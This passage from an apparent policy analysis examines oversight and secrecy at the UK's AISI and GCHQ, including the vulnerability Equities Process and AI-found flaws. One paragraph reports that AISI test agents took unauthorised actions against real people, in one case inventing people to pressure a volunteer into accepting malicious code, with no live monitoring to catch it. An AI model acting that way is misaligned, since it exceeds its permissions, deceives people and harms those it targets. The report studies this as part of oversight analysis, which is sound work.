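The committee has also struggled to stay independent. In 2025 Beamish warned of an "oversight crisis" and said the government had "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards around the committee. The Cabinet Office controlled the committee's staff and resources, although the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office (The Record, *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*). Jarvis (2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*) told Parliament that the government agreed in April 2026 to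 the extra money the committee had requested, and that officials were still working with the committee on how it should operate in future. The money should help, but it does not settle who controls the staff.

### What AISI keeps to itself

AISI has withheld details of its work almost from the beginning. In May 2024 it published test results for five leading models, which it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers could not tell which models these were or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. The results were therefore of little use to a company choosing which model to buy.

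That October, AISI explained its precautions in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It divided staff into groups that saw only what they needed for their work. It gave code names to each main AI company and each test of an unreleased model. AISI was protecting developers' commercial secrets as well as knowledge of how to misuse their models. It also wanted to keep some of its methods from the developers, which is reasonable, since a company that knew the exact test could train its model to pass.

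Ministers have been just as guarded. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister refused to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or had access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). In February he gave much the same reply to a question about xAI's chatbot (Narayan (2026), in *Grok*), and he repeated it in March.

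AISI had already published its tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, so such access was public knowledge. Ministers' refusals to confirm access make more sense as a way to protect companies that decline to give it. If ministers confirmed every case, their silence about a model would suggest that its developer had refused. Security agencies use the same reasoning when they neither confirm nor deny a claim. But because access is voluntary, the public has a strong interest in knowing which companies withhold their models, and this policy makes that hard to find out.

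The institute can also be unusually frank. After its agents acted against real people in July 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. AISI acknowledged that some of its instructions had wrongly led the agents to believe the task was impossible within the rules, and that it had no live monitoring designed to catch such behaviour. It published a technical report and planned an outside review by the evaluation group METR.

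The difference between AISI and the GCHQ bodies is therefore one of degree. The NCSC publishes guidance and forecasts, and LASR's university partners depend on open publication, while AISI withholds some results to protect developers. But an outsider can request more from AISI under the Act and appeal if its department refuses.

### The dispute over AISI's new name

When Peter Kyle renamed AISI in February 2025, critics feared that it would become more like a security agency. The renamed institute's scope would no longer include bias or freedom of speech. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. He saw a government "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'".

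The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) focused on AISI's new partnership with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. The institute, an American research group, thought the partnership showed that the government was becoming more interested in using frontier AI for defence and national security. It warned that weaknesses in the models could themselves threaten national security.

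Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change. In a statement published by UK Parliament, he said the name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on" and that his department dealt with bias and free speech elsewhere. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

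AISI's account from four months before the renaming mostly supports Hogarth. Its research on society then covered subjects such as manipulation and whether AI gives safe advice, and bias was not on its list of priorities. AISI continued its wider work after the renaming, studying whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter their users, and whether they disclose that they are AI. None of its posts up to October 2026, from before or after the renaming, mentions bias or discrimination in its title.

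The critics have a stronger case about what AISI might have done later. If the police began using a frontier model that treated some groups unfairly, AISI would have the access and engineers to investigate, but its remit now gives it a reason not to. The coloured labels and code names all date from before the renaming, so closer ties with the security agencies did not create the habit of secrecy.

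### When GCHQ finds a software flaw

GCHQ faces its hardest decisions about secrecy when it finds a flaw in software that both Britain and its intelligence targets use. Suppose an analyst discovers a way into email software that a hostile state's foreign ministry and British hospitals both use. GCHQ can tell the maker, which will fix the flaw for everyone, or it can keep quiet and read the ministry's email, leaving the hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

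GCHQ makes this choice through its Equities Process, which it made public in November 2018. An "equity" is a flaw that GCHQ knows about. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office (IPCO) oversees the agencies' use of their powers, set out the stages in the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. Officials start by assuming that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies examines the flaw. Difficult cases can reach an Equity Board, which includes other departments when necessary and usually has a chair from the NCSC. Above the board, an oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process is working and can settle disputes.

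GCHQ can keep a flaw secret only if doing so has a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. GCHQ reviews each decision within 12 months, or sooner if new evidence appears, ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports.

Critics see a conflict of interest. The NCSC exists to protect hospitals and companies, but it belongs to an agency that collects intelligence by exploiting some of the flaws that put them at risk. SecurityWeek called the result "effectively an arbitrary intelligence agency decision". It pointed out that GCHQ had no duty to report to the public, and that officials did not consider disclosing flaws they had received from the American NSA. It also said that only GCHQ and the NCSC took part, which overlooks the other departments that can sit on the board. In *The UK government publishes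 a vulnerability equities process*, however, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the presumption of disclosure.

The NCSC replied that separation would make things worse. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, an NCSC official argued that the intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws anyway, and that a separate NCSC would be less likely to see what they found and would have less say in what happened next. The official called the idea of disclosing everything "naïve".

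This is a good argument for including defenders in the decision, but it does not show that they win often enough. There is some evidence that they do win. Security Affairs' *The British GCHQ has disclosed dozens vulnerabilities this year* (2016) reports that the agency disclosed more than 20 flaws in part of 2016, including a serious one in the Firefox browser and two in the software that runs iPhones. Nobody can say whether these were most of the flaws it found without knowing how many it kept secret.

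Even a single disclosure can be hard to interpret. After GCHQ reported a powerful flaw to Microsoft, a writer in Lawfare suggested three explanations: GCHQ had found it and chosen to give it up, GCHQ had been using it until an opponent captured it, or GCHQ had caught someone else using it. The writer thought all three reflected well on GCHQ, but only the first would show that GCHQ puts defence ahead of its own spying.

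Outside oversight has improved. The commissioner's staff first inspected the process in 2019, at the request of GCHQ's director, and recommended changes to its decision-making. The oversight has had a legal basis since December 2022. Inspectors can see the flaws that GCHQ keeps secret, which SecurityWeek and Lawfare could not.

### Do flaws found by AI change the balance?

Keeping a flaw secret makes most sense when nobody else is likely to find it. AI has made it much more likely that others will, as the patch wave of 2026 showed, and this strengthens the case for disclosure. A criminal with a capable model may now find in an afternoon a weakness that took GCHQ's best analysts months to find.

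It also makes a 12-month review look slow. OpenAI's July 2026 model could not complete Zero Energy, but its November model completed it every time. If GCHQ decided in July to keep a flaw secret because rivals were unlikely to find it, that judgement could have been out of date by November. GCHQ could instead test each new frontier model on the flaws it holds and disclose any that the model finds.

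There are also reasons to keep flaws secret. As companies use AI to repair their software, the remaining flaws will become rarer and more valuable to an intelligence agency. And disclosure helps only people who install the update before attackers work out what it fixes.

The disclosure process suits flaws in AI models less well. Disclosure normally works because the maker can repair the product, but no developer can fully repair a language model's weakness to prompt injection. Publishing a new form of the attack might therefore put users at risk for a long time. Keeping it from the developer would be worse, since the developer could at least add filters or restrict what the model can do. In September 2025 AISI and the NCSC published joint work on how far the usual methods of reporting software flaws could apply to AI safeguards.

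AISI's tests may also give GCHQ software flaws to disclose or keep secret. The models in the latest tests did original security research, and a future test could uncover an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. If AISI reported the flaw straight to the software's maker, GCHQ would have little to decide. If AISI told the NCSC first, GCHQ could consider keeping it secret. It is unclear which AISI would do, but reporting directly to the maker would better suit a civilian institute that asks software companies to trust it.

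Each year, GCHQ could publish how many flaws it disclosed and how many it kept secret, with separate figures for those that AI had found. These figures could show whether AI has changed its decisions, without naming any flaw.
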